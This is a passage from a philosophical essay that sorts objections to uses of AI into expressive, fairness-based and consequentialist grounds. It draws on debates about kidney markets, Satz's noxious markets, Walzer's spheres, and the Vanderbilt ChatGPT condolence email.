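Anderson and Pildes think consequences matter, since a person who respects others will care what happens to them. But they deny that expressive and material harms can be added up on one scale. In their view, people may act only in ways consistent with the right attitude toward one another, and within that limit they should look after one another's other interests.

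One of their legal examples fits the theory better than Shaw does, because the objection in it doesn't depend on the impression people get from a map. Around 1970, the city of Richmond, Virginia, annexed land, which reduced the Black share of its population from 52 to 42 percent. It later replaced citywide elections with nine wards, four of which had large Black majorities. The Supreme Court found that the wards fairly reflected Black voters' strength, so the annexation had no discriminatory effect. It still held that the annexation would be unlawful if the city had made it for a racist purpose.

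The theory has to explain how a city or a company can have an attitude. Anderson and Pildes answer that a group has an attitude when its members are jointly committed to expressing it. For example, the members of a residents' association might all dislike one neighbour but agree to keep personal dislikes out of its business. The association could then be friendly to him and invite him to its parties, even though none of its members likes him.

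Simon Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, agrees with much of this but finds a contradiction in it. A joint commitment has to be open, so the members must know about it, yet Anderson and Pildes also say that a group can express contempt without realising it. Blackburn adds that the teenagers with the car horn have simply forgotten their neighbours, so they are not acting on any principle about them. He calls expressive harm an "unnecessary mongrel", a mixture of the language of harm with the separate claim that some reasons and expressions are impermissible. His criticism matters for organisations that buy software without thinking about the people it will affect. Those people can fairly protest against being overlooked, but it would be a stretch to say that the organisation has adopted a principle of contempt.

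The legal scholar Matthew Adler was a more hostile critic. His *Expressive Theories of Law: A Skeptical Overview* denied that what a law expresses bears on whether it is right. He noted that a utilitarian can agree that officials should choose their words carefully, because words have effects. Anderson and Pildes replied that he had confused expression with language. A judge who tells a vicious criminal that the state condemns him, and then lets him go, has not really condemned him. A government that put up signs at public toilets saying that Jews were welcome might only show its unease about them.

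In his rejoinder, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler said that he had criticised only theories on which laws have meaning in the way sentences do. He agreed with his opponents that they had "failed to join issue". His criticism therefore applies to the claim that a policy sends the wrong message, but not to the claim that it treats people with contempt.

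### Judging the code by its costs

Some critics of markets also argue that a transaction is wrong because of what it communicates or symbolises. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski call such objections semiotic in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015). Critics may say that buying a thing shows that the buyer sees it as merely useful, that selling it signals disrespect whatever the seller thinks, or that money makes a close relationship seem distant.

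Brennan and Jaworski ask the reader to imagine a market that exploits nobody, violates no rights and harms no third party, so that only its meaning is left to object to. They then argue that this meaning is a convention. Among the Merina people of Madagascar, for example, a husband is expected to give his wife cash after sex, and it would be disrespectful not to.

If a meaning is a convention, people can ask what harm it does them. Brennan and Jaworski imagine that, through some strange law of physics, an infant died whenever anyone said "I respect you as an end in yourself!" People would have to find another way to express respect. Their more realistic cases include a culture that regards contraception as contempt for life, which tends to keep women poor, and one that thinks life insurance expresses a wish to profit from death, which leaves orphans to depend on charity.

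Brennan and Jaworski apply this reasoning to kidneys and other organs. Suppose that a well-regulated market would save hundreds of thousands of lives a year without exploiting anyone. People who still objected that it turned the body into a commodity would be defending a convention that prevents those lives from being saved. Brennan and Jaworski think the objectors should change the convention, and that if they can't, individuals are justified in ignoring it and trading anyway, even though doing so expresses disrespect.

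They are saying more than that lives outweigh symbols. They hold that the code of meanings gives no reason by itself to condemn the market, and that we have reason to condemn the code because the market is useful. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, had argued similarly that legal statements with bad consequences should not become law, even if they seem noble. He rejected the complaint that tradable pollution permits treat nature as an ordinary good with a price, at least if the trading saved billions of dollars and protected nature equally well.

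The argument is persuasive when people must give up a lot to follow a convention, but much less so when they give up almost nothing. A racial insult means what it does only by convention, but someone who uses it today still insults people, and it is easy to choose another word. Brennan and Jaworski can accept this, since a convention that does no damage passes their test. The philosopher David Rondel observes in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended* (2021) that the test can also count against markets. If people's comfort with buying and selling something turned out to have bad results, they would have the same kind of reason to become less comfortable with it.

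### Stances, preferences and goods

Daniel Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that symbols are conventions and that the benefits of markets matter more. But he thinks many critics of markets are talking about the attitudes that actions embody, not about symbols. If his father bakes him a pie and he accepts it as a gift, he will see a reason to say thank you, and his thanks will embody the way he values the pie without needing to symbolise it. A cruel joke at his mother's expense would embody disrespect for her, even in a society where people admire cruelty to mothers as a sign of noble independence. An auction of children for adoption might be wrong in the same way, because it applies the norms of price and sale to a child.

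The joke is a convincing case because the son is clearly willing to hurt his mother for a laugh. The stance of bidders at the auction is less clear. A couple might bid all their savings because they already love a particular child and have no other way to bring her home. The organisers are easier to criticise, because they hand each child to the highest bidder without asking who would be a good parent. Layman argues only that Brennan and Jaworski have not refuted such objections, not that any of them succeeds.

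Julian Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of “Meaning”*, doubts that any objection here is really about meaning. Smoke on the horizon indicates fire because fire causes smoke, and no convention can change that. If people have agreed to use smoke as a call to war, it also expresses that call, but they could agree on a different signal. A market that indicates something bad is objectionable because of that bad thing. If it expresses something bad only by convention, Brennan and Jaworski can say that the convention should change.

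Jonker uses this dilemma against Anthony Booth, who argues that anyone who accepts a market price signals that the good can be compared with money. A society that allowed the sale of sex while believing that sex and money cannot be compared would be untrue to itself. Jonker replies that a buyer accepts only the terms of a deal and can still believe that what she bought cannot be compared with money. If her purchase also seems to endorse the market, Jonker argues, that is a matter of convention.

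The dilemma also applies to Shaw, where a district's strange shape might be either evidence that the state cared only about race or an insult in itself. If it is evidence, a neater map would only hide the problem. The dilemma doesn't defeat Layman's objections either, because they concern the stance people take. But calling them "expressive" then adds little, and Jonker thinks critics who emphasise expression invite the reply that they should stop feeling insulted.

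Jacob Sparks, in *Can't Buy Me Love*, argues that buying something expresses a preference for it, and that no convention could change this meaning. Brennan and Jaworski sold places in the acknowledgements of a book defending their view. Sparks realised that he would want to be thanked for having helped, which he could not buy. A person who regularly buys thanks, affection or votes, and never tries to earn them, shows how little he values the kind that people can only give. Sparks admits that a single purchase may not show this, especially if the kind that is given is not available. He thinks votes are the best case for limiting a market, because a voter who sells her vote can no longer give it to the candidate she approves of.

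Brennan and Jaworski had already written that some semiotic objections are "parasitic" on others. Critics say that sweatshops show disrespect because they exploit people, and would see no disrespect if the exploitation stopped. Similarly, if bought affection makes real affection harder to find, that is simply a bad consequence. Sparks answers that if he tossed a bowling ball out of a fourth-floor window, he would show a careless attitude to the people below, whether or not it hit anyone. This is a good reply, but the objection still depends on a risk of harm, even if no harm results. Tossing the ball is careless because falling bowling balls tend to injure people. If bought affection posed no risk to the real kind, buying it would not be careless in this way.

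Rondel thinks the debate has focused too much on what markets mean, whereas critics such as Anderson begin with the meaning of the good. He compares markets with lotteries, which nobody thinks have an essential meaning. Assigning sexual partners by lottery would still be wrong or incoherent because of what a sexual relationship is. He also distinguishes a single sale from a whole system of laws and institutions for selling something, and says critics usually object to the system. A story about one harmless sale therefore does little to answer them.

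The obvious response is that the meanings of goods are conventions too. Rondel accepts that people could think differently about friendship, but he asks whether they should. Comparing costs and benefits can't settle this alone, because it requires an account of what counts as a benefit. If a society began to call hired companions friends, its statistics would show less loneliness, but a person who wanted someone to like her would be no better off. Rondel quotes Anderson's point that a market can be called more efficient only if it supplies the same good as before. This argument works well against buying friendship but badly against buying kidneys.

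### Judgement and comfort from a program

The philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans them, and that social context determines what is demeaning. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she takes an example from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. In South African prisons under apartheid, Black prisoners had to wear shorts, while white and Asian prisoners wore long trousers. Shorts suited the climate, but in the English upper-class tradition small boys wore them, so the prisons were treating grown men as children.

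Karoline Reinhardt argues in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* that this theory suits algorithms because it requires neither an intention to demean nor a victim who feels demeaned. People often don't know that a program has sorted them, and a program that learns from data can demean a group without any developer intending it. Reinhardt explains why demeaning people is wrong in any society by drawing on Kant, who thought that we owe everyone respect in how we act, whatever we feel. Unlike Hellman, she thinks the wrong does not depend on a comparison with how others are treated, so on her view the shorts would have demeaned Black prisoners even if white prisoners had worn them too.

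The shorts were insulting partly because of a convention that associated them with small boys. Without it, they would have been sensible clothes for a hot country. But the authorities' contempt did not depend on that convention, and they could have shown it in other ways. Advising a prisoner to revise the meaning of shorts would have helped him little, because he had no say in what the authorities thought of him.

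Much the same is true of decisions made by machines. Reinhardt says that algorithms operate without intentions, so if a program's verdict shows contempt, the contempt is that of the people who chose to use it. The example of the man who avoids the hospital suggests looking for it in their reasons for using the program. Suppose an employer lays off 400 people and has a program break the news and comfort each of them. The managers might use the program because the story is about to leak and they can't reach everyone that evening, though they can call the next day. Or they might use it because they find such conversations unpleasant. The program's words could be identical, but in the second case the managers are avoiding people they ought to face. In a third case, nobody at the company thought about how the staff would hear. The staff could then complain of neglect without having to show that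 the company despised them.

The woman who applied for housing can't tell from a rejection letter why the office uses a program. The office may have found that the program makes fewer mistakes than its staff do, or it may have decided that poor applicants aren't worth staff time. She could learn more from whether the office corrects the program's mistakes, and whether it would let the same program decide the cases of people it was eager to please.

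In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (2024), Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark propose distinguishing harms from wrongs, which would help here. Following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, they define a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust treatment. In one of their examples, a company's hiring program rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a legally protected group. She would never have worked there and happily takes a job elsewhere, so the company has wronged her without harming her. By contrast, an employee whom a program justifiably selects for redundancy is harmed but not wronged.

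In these terms, an expressive harm is better described as a wrong, which may or may not also involve harm. That answers part of Blackburn's complaint about the mongrel. But not every harmless wrong is an expressive one. The rejected applicant can complain of plain discrimination, which is a matter of fairness, without saying anything about the company's attitude.

Diberardino and her colleagues also discuss a hospital program that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it measured illness by the cost of care. They say the program wronged the white patients too, even though they received extra care. This is hard to accept. The white patients had good reason to object to the system, but a person can object to an injustice without being a victim of it.

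### If people came to prefer machines

Suppose that in twenty years most people regard a machine's decision as a courtesy. They remember human officials as tired and prejudiced, and they suspect favouritism when an official writes to them personally. The woman who felt that the office thought her unimportant, merely because a program had judged her, would no longer have that complaint, because it depended on a convention that links a person's importance to how much human attention she receives. If programs made much better decisions, Brennan and Jaworski would have a good case for speeding up that change. In the meantime, the office could respect the convention with little effort by giving applicants the name and telephone number of someone who will talk to them. Having staff read every file would be harder to defend if it meant that families waited months longer for a home.

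She would still have a complaint if the office knew that its program made serious mistakes and didn't fix them because poor applicants rarely appeal. That shows disregard for people under any convention, since they need somewhere to live whatever a machine's decision symbolises. She could object even if the program had happened to get her own case right, just as people on the pavement can object to a bowling ball that misses them. But she would lose this objection too if the office made the program reliable and gave applicants a proper way to appeal.

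Comfort is less straightforward, because the change could alter what people want from it. A worker who wants her manager to be sorry that she has lost her job does not get that from a program, however normal such programs have become. If she only wants help understanding her redundancy pay and staying calm, a program may provide it very well.

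## How objections from fairness and from consequences work

Suppose a company lays off a call-centre worker and uses a program to comfort her. A year earlier, it had paid each of its staff $200 to let it record their calls, and it used the recordings to train the program that replaced them. She might also object that the staff had no real choice, that $200 was far too little, or that the program put people at other companies out of work without anyone asking them. These are all complaints about unfairness, but answering one may not answer the others.

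### Bargains and bystanders

Cohen (2014), in *Regulating the Organ Market*, takes his test for coercion from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. A proposal is coercive if the recipient has no reasonable alternative to accepting it and the proposer has no right to make it. Wertheimer imagines a sick man whose doctor will treat him only for $100, a fair price. The man has no acceptable alternative, whether the doctor is in private practice or works for a national health service and must by law treat him for free. But only the health service doctor coerces him, because a private doctor is entitled to charge.

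The call-centre staff had no reasonable alternative if refusing meant dismissal and there was no other work nearby. Whether the company coerced them then depends on whether it was entitled to insist. If the law gave staff a right to refuse, threatening to dismiss them for using it was coercion.

This test is narrower than Sandel's argument from coercion, which treats poverty itself as the pressure. Someone who offers a starving peasant money for a kidney may be entitled to make the offer. The peasant could still have a complaint, but it might be against a state that owed him enough to live on. Wertheimer also leaves room to distinguish someone who finds people in need from someone who causes the need, such as a rescuer who pushes a man into the water before demanding a fee to save him. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a cheap AI tutor in a town without a school is easier to defend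 than one that first lobbied to close the school.

One party can exploit another without threatening them. It does so if it benefits from a deal that harms the other or is unfair to them, and if it gets their agreement by taking advantage of a weakness without which they would ordinarily refuse. Exploitation can leave both sides better off. The call-centre staff gained $200, but the company may still have exploited them if the recordings were worth far more and the staff agreed only because they were behind with the rent.

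Undue inducement is almost the opposite complaint, that an offer is generous enough to overwhelm a person's judgement. If the company had paid $50,000 for the recordings, few people would have called that exploitation, but some might have worried that the staff would stop thinking about what they were giving up. Cohen is especially sceptical of this objection. Generous pay usually counts in an employer's favour, so a critic has to show that the money made people reason badly. He finds an argument from paternalism stronger, though it requires both a defect in someone's consent and an expected harm to them. Staff who did not know what the recordings were for did not properly consent, however large their bonus.

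The workers at other companies made no bargain, so their complaint is about unfair distribution. In Cohen's version, once sales become legal, a patient who would have received a donated kidney loses it to someone who can pay. She has this complaint even if legal sales increase the total number of kidneys. But Cohen also questions whether the existing distribution of organs is just, which matters because people can lose an advantage they should never have had. If a program that treats applicants evenly replaces a hiring manager who always favoured graduates of his own college, those graduates will get fewer jobs but suffer no injustice.

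A remedy for one kind of unfairness can fail to fix another or make it worse. A rule that only people above a certain income may sell a kidney would protect the poor from exploitation, but it would also deny them the money. In Iran, at least in theory, only the government may legally buy organs, and it does not allocate them by ability to pay. That protects poor patients, but it does not reduce the poverty that leads people to sell.

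### Satz on noxious markets

The philosopher Debra Satz focuses more on whether a market lets people deal with one another as equals than on single bargains. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, Satz (2010) calls the most troubling markets "noxious" and gives four signs of them: weak agency, vulnerability, extreme harm to individuals and extreme harm to society.

Agency is weak when people do not understand a deal, or when someone else makes it for them, as parents do when they send a child to work. One side is vulnerable when it is so needy that it will accept almost any terms. A market does extreme harm to individuals if it leaves them below a minimum level of well-being or of control over their own lives. It does extreme harm to society if it undermines the conditions people need to make claims on one another without begging or pushing each other around.

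A high score on a single mark can be enough to make a market objectionable. The diamond trade that pays for a civil war scores high on harm, and also on weak agency, since most of the people the war kills had no part in the sale. Satz sees no need to ask what diamonds mean in order to object to this trade. The remedy also depends on which marks a market has. If agency is weak, better information may help, and if people are vulnerable, the state can give them money or another source of supply. She would ban a market only when regulation cannot stop it from undermining people's equal standing.

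Satz illustrates the importance of standing with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's telling, the *Titanic* had enough lifeboats for first class, and steerage passengers were to go down with the ship. Satz changes the story so that all the passengers have the same amount of money and know the risks, and some choose a cheaper ticket without a place in a lifeboat. She thinks many people would still feel uncomfortable, even though poverty and ignorance can't be the reason. She attributes the discomfort to the extreme power that people in the boats would have over those in the water, since they could demand anything for a seat. A simpler explanation is that everyone has a duty to rescue a drowning passenger, whatever ticket he bought. But Satz also points out that once the cheap ticket exists, some people may have to take it or lose their jobs, and a duty to rescue does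 not address that pressure.

In *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, Satz (2023) argues that a market can damage democracy even when the traders are well informed and evenly matched. Adam Smith feared that a life of repetitive work would leave people unable to judge public affairs. In the 1960s, Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba found that, in five countries, workers whose employers consulted them about their jobs felt more competent as citizens. On this view, a program that directs warehouse staff minute by minute could be objectionable even if the pay were good. However, Almond and Verba found only a correlation, and confident people may be more likely to get jobs where employers consult them.

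### Kidney chains and kidney sales

Satz also thinks that critics such as Sandel have misidentified what upsets people. A religious person can buy a Bible without believing that the price expresses its worth, so selling a good need not degrade it. As chief economist of the World Bank, Lawrence Summers argued in a memo that moving polluting industries to poor countries made economic sense. The memo was leaked and caused an outcry. Satz notes that a person could join the outcry and still accept trade in pollution permits within the United States, so the objection need not have been to putting a price on pollution.

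Satz's best example, in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, is the kidney exchange chain. Suppose a woman wants to give her husband a kidney, but his immune system would reject it. If a stranger gives him one, she can give hers to another patient, whose own incompatible donor then gives to someone else. One such chain linked 60 people. After the first donor, people give a kidney so that someone they love can have one, which makes the chain a kind of trade. Yet people respond to these chains very differently than they do to kidney sales. Satz thinks the important difference is that nobody can use money to get a kidney from a chain, which puts rich and poor on the same footing. She concludes that inequality, rather than a view about the meaning of body parts, drives the opposition to sales.

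A defender of the corruption objection can reply that chains also differ from sales in how people value the kidneys. The wife gives hers up to save her husband, without putting a price on it, and it saves someone else, so everyone involved values kidneys as things that keep people alive. Cohen has argued that trading a child for a Volkswagen is no better than selling the child, so the absence of cash is not enough by itself to make an exchange acceptable. But the defender can say that trading a kidney for a kidney is a different kind of exchange from trading it for a car. Both theories therefore predict that people will accept chains, so the example cannot show which is right.

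A better test would keep the payment but remove the advantage of the rich. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, surveyed 2,666 Americans in this way. Each respondent compared the current ban on payment with one alternative, in which either the patient paid the donor or a public agency paid and allocated the kidneys by medical need and similar criteria. If payment brought no extra transplants, 64 percent supported it when the agency paid and 49 percent when the patient did. If it met the whole demand for kidneys, the figures were 77 and 63 percent. Having the agency pay instead of the patient raised support as much as an increase of about 57 percentage points in transplants.

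Respondents disliked payment by patients mainly because they thought it allocated kidneys unfairly. Their support varied little with whether donors received $30,000 or $100,000, or whether the payment was in cash or in forms such as tuition vouchers. Cash did raise more moral concerns, as someone who makes the corruption objection would expect, but not enough to change many people's answers. In an earlier experiment, Elias, Lacetera and Macis, in *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, found that the median respondent would accept payment by an agency if it raised the supply of kidneys by six percentage points, but would accept payment by patients only if it raised the supply by thirty.

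These results are good evidence that inequality matters a lot to people. They do not show that it is their only concern, since 23 percent still preferred the ban when an agency paid and every patient who needed a kidney would get one. Some of these people may have thought that the body should not have a price. Others may have worried that only the poor would sell, which is also a concern about inequality. A version in which only well-off people could sell would help tell the two groups apart.

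Sandel answered Satz in Boston Review's *Keeping Markets in Their Place*, but he did not discuss the chain. He said that fairness is no firmer a foundation, because people disagree about what it requires just as they disagree about how to value goods. Another example in the essay would have supported his case better. Arguing against libertarians, he imagined a rich collector who buys a human kidney to display on his mantelpiece. If the seller were equally rich, inequality could not explain why the sale seemed wrong. Satz might call the sale merely distasteful, since she thinks people in a liberal society have a right to be crude, but that would be a judgement about what the law should allow.

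Satz's own theory also seems to depend on what some goods are for. She opposes the sale of votes partly because the rich would buy up political power. But she also describes a republican view on which citizens vote after deliberating together about the common good, so selling votes would be wrong even if the rich did not end up with them. This is hard to distinguish from the claim that a sale corrupts the vote. Her list of harms to society also includes the weakening of people's concern for others, which Cohen would count as consequentialist corruption. Inequality probably explains more of the public's reaction to kidney sales than Sandel allows, but it does not account for all of Satz's own objections.

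### When the meaning of a good decides who gets it

The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought the two explanations were compatible. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that the meaning a society gives to a good determines how it may distribute that good. If medical care is for the sick, it should go to people according to need. A rich man who buys his way ahead of a sicker patient misunderstands what medicine is for, and for the same reason he takes more than his share. He does nobody an injustice by owning a better yacht, because the purpose of a yacht doesn't determine who should have one.

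Walzer divides social life into spheres, such as the market, politics, education and medicine, each with its own principle of distribution. In his just society, people cannot convert success in one sphere into advantages in another, so wealth does not buy better medical care and political office does not bring better schooling for the official's children. He calls it tyranny when the same people do best in every sphere.

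Satz finds Walzer's appeal to what goods mean hopeless as a general basis for limiting markets, because people disagree about what many goods mean. Many Americans think the state should provide health care only where markets fail, for example by covering the old and those who cannot afford insurance. Telling them that medicine means care according to need only restates the disagreement. Walzer's theory also relies on custom, which Sandel saw as a weakness. If a society stopped thinking of medicine as something for the sick, the patient who lost her place in the queue would no longer have a complaint under his theory, although she would be just as ill.

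People can agree on how to distribute a good and still lose something else they valued about it. Trappenburg (2025) argues in *Defending the Medical Sphere* that Walzer's ideas helped preserve medical care according to need through decades of marketisation, but that professional norms, such as the rule that doctors should not advertise, disappeared. A health service can therefore distribute care fairly even though the character of that care has changed, and the corruption objection is about this change.

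*From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (Sharon, 2021) applies Walzer's theory to technology companies in health care. Sharon thinks the usual criticism, that these companies represent the market invading medicine, is too simple, because the companies and their partners also appeal to technical expertise, patient empowerment and the good of society. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said that the company made no money from ResearchKit, its software for running medical studies on iPhones. Sharon does not take such statements at face value, but even if Cook was right, skill in handling data could give a company a say in which diseases researchers study. The company would then have turned an advantage in one sphere into power in another without selling anything.

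During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built a contact-tracing system that won praise for protecting users' privacy. According to PublicSpaces' *Thinking beyond privacy*, the companies gave up access to the data but became indispensable partners for health services. Radboud University's *New digital tool reveals spheres of influence of big tech companies* reports that Sharon's research group holds that companies also use their technical knowledge to gain unfair influence in education. For example, a school district that accepts free software and lesson plans from a company may find after a few years that it cannot teach without them.

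Sharon treats such a "sphere transgression" as a "red flag" that calls for closer investigation, according to a summary from the University of Amsterdam (2022). That is the right weight to give it, because dependence alone is not tyranny. Hospitals also depend on electricity companies, but those companies have no say in how doctors treat patients. An investigator would need to find out whether a hospital could change its supplier, and whether the supplier's preferences had altered what the hospital studies or whom it treats.

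### Unfair uses of AI

Unequal access is the simplest form of unfairness in AI. If a good AI tutor costs $200 a month, children whose parents can pay for it will pull ahead of those whose parents can't. A public subsidy would answer this objection. Wider access does not help when a program makes more mistakes about some people than about others. For example, one hospital program underestimated how ill Black patients were, and it would do more harm if more hospitals used it.

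A program can also exclude people without being arbitrary in any ordinary sense. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI law and ethics, considers the view that a fair procedure is predictable, follows its rules and has a rational basis. A hiring program could meet all of these conditions and still exclude the same disadvantaged group at every company that uses it. If a prejudiced manager rejects an applicant, she can apply to another firm, but if the program rejects her, applying to another firm that uses it will not help.

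A program's judgement about a person may help bring about the outcome it predicts. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's observation that when a credit-scoring program labels a borrower a risk, the lender charges her more, which makes her more likely to default. Gabriel also warns that requirements of fairness can conflict, because applying the same rule to everyone may produce very different results for different groups.

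People also object when companies profit from work they did not pay for. Sharon describes critics who say that companies exploit patients by making money from the experiences they share online to help one another. (Artists make a similar complaint about training data.) The companies clearly benefit, but the patients get something too, so the charge of exploitation depends on whether the terms are unfair and whether the companies took advantage of the patients' need for information. Some propose giving people property rights in their data so that they can sell it. Payment would answer the fairness objection but strengthen the corruption objection, because, as Sharon notes, some critics object to bringing the market into something people did for one another freely.

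As AI becomes cheaper, human service may become something that only the better-off can buy. A clinic might let patients who pay extra see a doctor while everyone else sees a program. If the program makes more mistakes than the doctor, the patients who pay less are less safe, as on the *Titanic*. If it is as accurate as the doctor, they can complain of getting less than their share only if it can be shown that a doctor's attention is part of what makes care good. In this case, as Walzer thought, the fairness objection depends on a claim about the good being distributed.

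### Totals and shares

Anyone who objects to a use of AI because of its consequences has to compare it with what would have happened without it. Showing that marking software does some harm is not enough, because tired teachers also did some harm when they marked the work themselves.

Some opposition to kidney sales depends on their consequences. In their 2019 survey, Elias and colleagues found that 18 percent of respondents opposed payment if it brought no extra transplants but supported it once the increase was large enough. Most respondents held the same view at every level of supply, with 46 percent supporting payment and 21 percent opposing it.

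An objection from fairness can diverge from one from consequences, as an invented example shows. A group of clinics serves 1,000 patients, of whom 100 speak little of the local language. Nurses currently decide how urgently each patient needs care. The clinics could use a program for everyone instead, which is faster than the nurses but often misinterprets what the 100 say. They could also use the program for the 900 and keep nurses for the 100, but paying the nurses would leave less money to treat the 900. The table shows how many healthy days each arrangement adds in a year.

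| Arrangement | Each of the 900 | Each of the 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses for everyone | 10 | 6 | 9,600 |
| Program for everyone | 12 | 3 | 11,100 |
| Program for the 900, nurses for the 100 | 11 | 6 | 10,500 |

A consequentialist who counts every healthy day equally will choose the program for everyone, because it has the highest total. The 900 gain 1,800 days in total, and the 100 lose 300. But the 100 were already worse off, and the program halves what they get. They can object that this is unfair without disputing the figures.

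Economists judge such a change by two standards. It is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be ahead, whether or not they do. Moving everyone from nurses to the program meets only the Kaldor–Hicks standard. The mixed arrangement is a Pareto improvement over using nurses for everyone, since the 900 gain a day each and the 100 lose nothing.

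Compensation could turn the program for everyone into a Pareto improvement too. Suppose every patient values a healthy day at $100. Each of the 900 has gained $200 worth of health, and each of the 100 has lost $300 worth. If each of the 900 paid $40, each of the 100 would receive $360, and everyone would be better off than they were with the nurses. However, the Kaldor–Hicks standard does not require this payment, and without it the 100 are worse off.

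Even if the patients were actually paid, the fairness objection might remain. Satz borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a starving person would rather build a monument to her god than eat properly. Someone with a duty to feed her does not therefore have a duty to pay for the monument. Similarly, the 100 patients may have a claim to medical care but not to its cash value. But if they would rather have the $360, it would be odd to deny them the money in the name of fairness to them.

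Gabriel applies the work of the philosopher John Rawls to AI systems that have become part of a society's main institutions. He argues that a technology fails a key requirement of justice if it makes the worst-off people worse off in absolute terms, whatever its other benefits. That rules out using the program for everyone, at least without compensation. The mixed arrangement meets this requirement, but Rawls's full standard also requires the worst-off to be as well off as any available design could make them. If the clinics could raise the 100 from six days to eight by spending more of the savings on interpreters, they would have to do so, even if the 900 gained less.

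A consequentialist can come closer to this position by giving more weight to benefits for people who have less. To prefer the nurses to the program for everyone, she would have to count a day for one of the 100 as worth more than six days for one of the 900. Compared with the program for everyone, the mixed arrangement leaves the 900 worse off by a total of 900 days and the 100 better off by a total of 300, so she would choose it if she counted a day for one of the 100 as worth more than three for one of the 900.

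The consequentialist objection can also apply when the fairness objection does not. If a program gave every patient five healthy days, none could complain of getting less than another. But it would leave every patient worse off than the nurses did, and a consequentialist would object for that reason alone.

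## Tests that tell the three objections apart

A person who opposes a use of AI may not know which of her reasons matters most to her. She can find out by imagining that one of the facts she complains about has changed and asking whether she would still object. Sandel did this when he supposed that a kidney seller was not poor, as did Brennan and Jaworski when they imagined a market that harmed nobody.

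### Five changes to the facts

The table lists five such tests for uses of AI.

| Test | Suppose that | If the objection disappears, it was about | If it remains, it may be about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | everyone can use the AI on the same terms, and the people whose work went into it are paid | fairness | the good itself, a disrespectful attitude, or bad effects overall |
| Performance | the machine does the job as well as a person, or better | bad effects overall | the good itself, a disrespectful attitude, or unfair shares |
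| Secrecy | nobody ever finds out | the effects of people knowing, such as hurt or lost trust | the good itself, unfairness, or harm that nobody notices |
| Changed meanings | people come to see the use as normal and polite | a convention | anything that doesn't depend on convention |
| Hired human | a paid stranger does the same job | AI in particular | handing the job to anyone else |

These tests are easy to misread, partly because equal access and payment do not remove every kind of unfairness. A translation program might be free to everyone, and its developer might have paid the translators whose work trained it, while other translators lost their jobs and got nothing. A critic who still objects has to imagine those translators compensated too before she can conclude that her objection is not about fairness.

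The performance test needs a measure that both sides accept. If part of a priest's job is to believe what he preaches, a program without beliefs does the job worse by definition, before anyone has compared results. It is better to compare results that an outsider could observe, such as how consoled the mourners feel, and then ask whether anything is missing. A better average can also hide losses for some people, as it did for the patients who spoke little of the local language.

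Supposing that nobody finds out about a use of AI often adds deception to the case. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people imagined using AI to write heartfelt messages to loved ones, and felt guiltier than if they had written the messages themselves. They might have felt guilty about the message or about pretending to have written it. A critic can remove the pretence by supposing that the sender admitted using AI but nobody noticed. Any objection that remains may still be about unfairness rather than intrinsic corruption, since a biased hiring program is unfair whether or not anyone discovers the bias.

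Unlike the other tests, the hired-human test shows whether AI is causing the problem, rather than which of the three grounds applies.

### An email after a shooting

In February 2023, a few days after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's school of education, emailed students and colleagues at the college. Two deans and a graduate assistant signed the email, which urged readers to build a safe and inclusive community. According to *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to console students!*, small print at the bottom called the text a "paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication".

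*Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023), an article in the student newspaper The Vanderbilt Hustler, reports reactions to the email. Samuel Lu, a student at the college, found it hard to take the message seriously when the sender had not taken time to "put their genuine thoughts and feelings into words". Bethanie Stauffer, a recent graduate, saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". Another student, Joseph Sexton, thought it showed that the administration saw students as "more customers than a community".

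Fairness explains little of this. The office sent everyone the same email, and nobody the newspaper quoted objected on behalf of the writers whose work had trained ChatGPT. Sexton did complain of a double standard, because people presumed students who used ChatGPT for coursework were cheating. Letting students use it on the same terms would have resolved that complaint. But he also said the email felt wrong "whether ChatGPT provided a single word or the entire spiel", and a fairer rule on coursework would not have changed that.

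The email was also badly written. It named Peabody only once, and it referred to several recent shootings in Michigan when there had been one. Lu would have had the same objection to an accurate and moving email, and he would not have been unusual. In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, the psychologists Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) studied how people judge those who hand tasks to AI. Collins's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* reports that they ran six studies with nearly 4,000 people in Britain, and that participants were harshest about love letters, apologies and wedding vows. According to Digital Watch's *Study warns against using AI for Valentine’s messages*, people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring and less trustworthy even when the writing was good and they had been open about using AI.

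In the secrecy test, we imagine that nobody read as far as the note at the bottom of the email. Readers would probably not have guessed that AI was involved, and there would have been no outcry. (The newspaper put the email through an OpenAI detection tool, which rated it as likely AI-generated, but according to OpenAI the tool caught only 26 percent of AI-written text.) Someone who objects only to the hurt and the loss of trust would then have no objection. Lu's complaint is harder to classify. He said he could not take the message seriously when he knew how little the sender had put into it, so it would not have bothered him if he hadn't known. But the senders would still not have found words of their own. If he thinks this made the email a poor condolence whether or not he knew, he is alleging intrinsic corruption.

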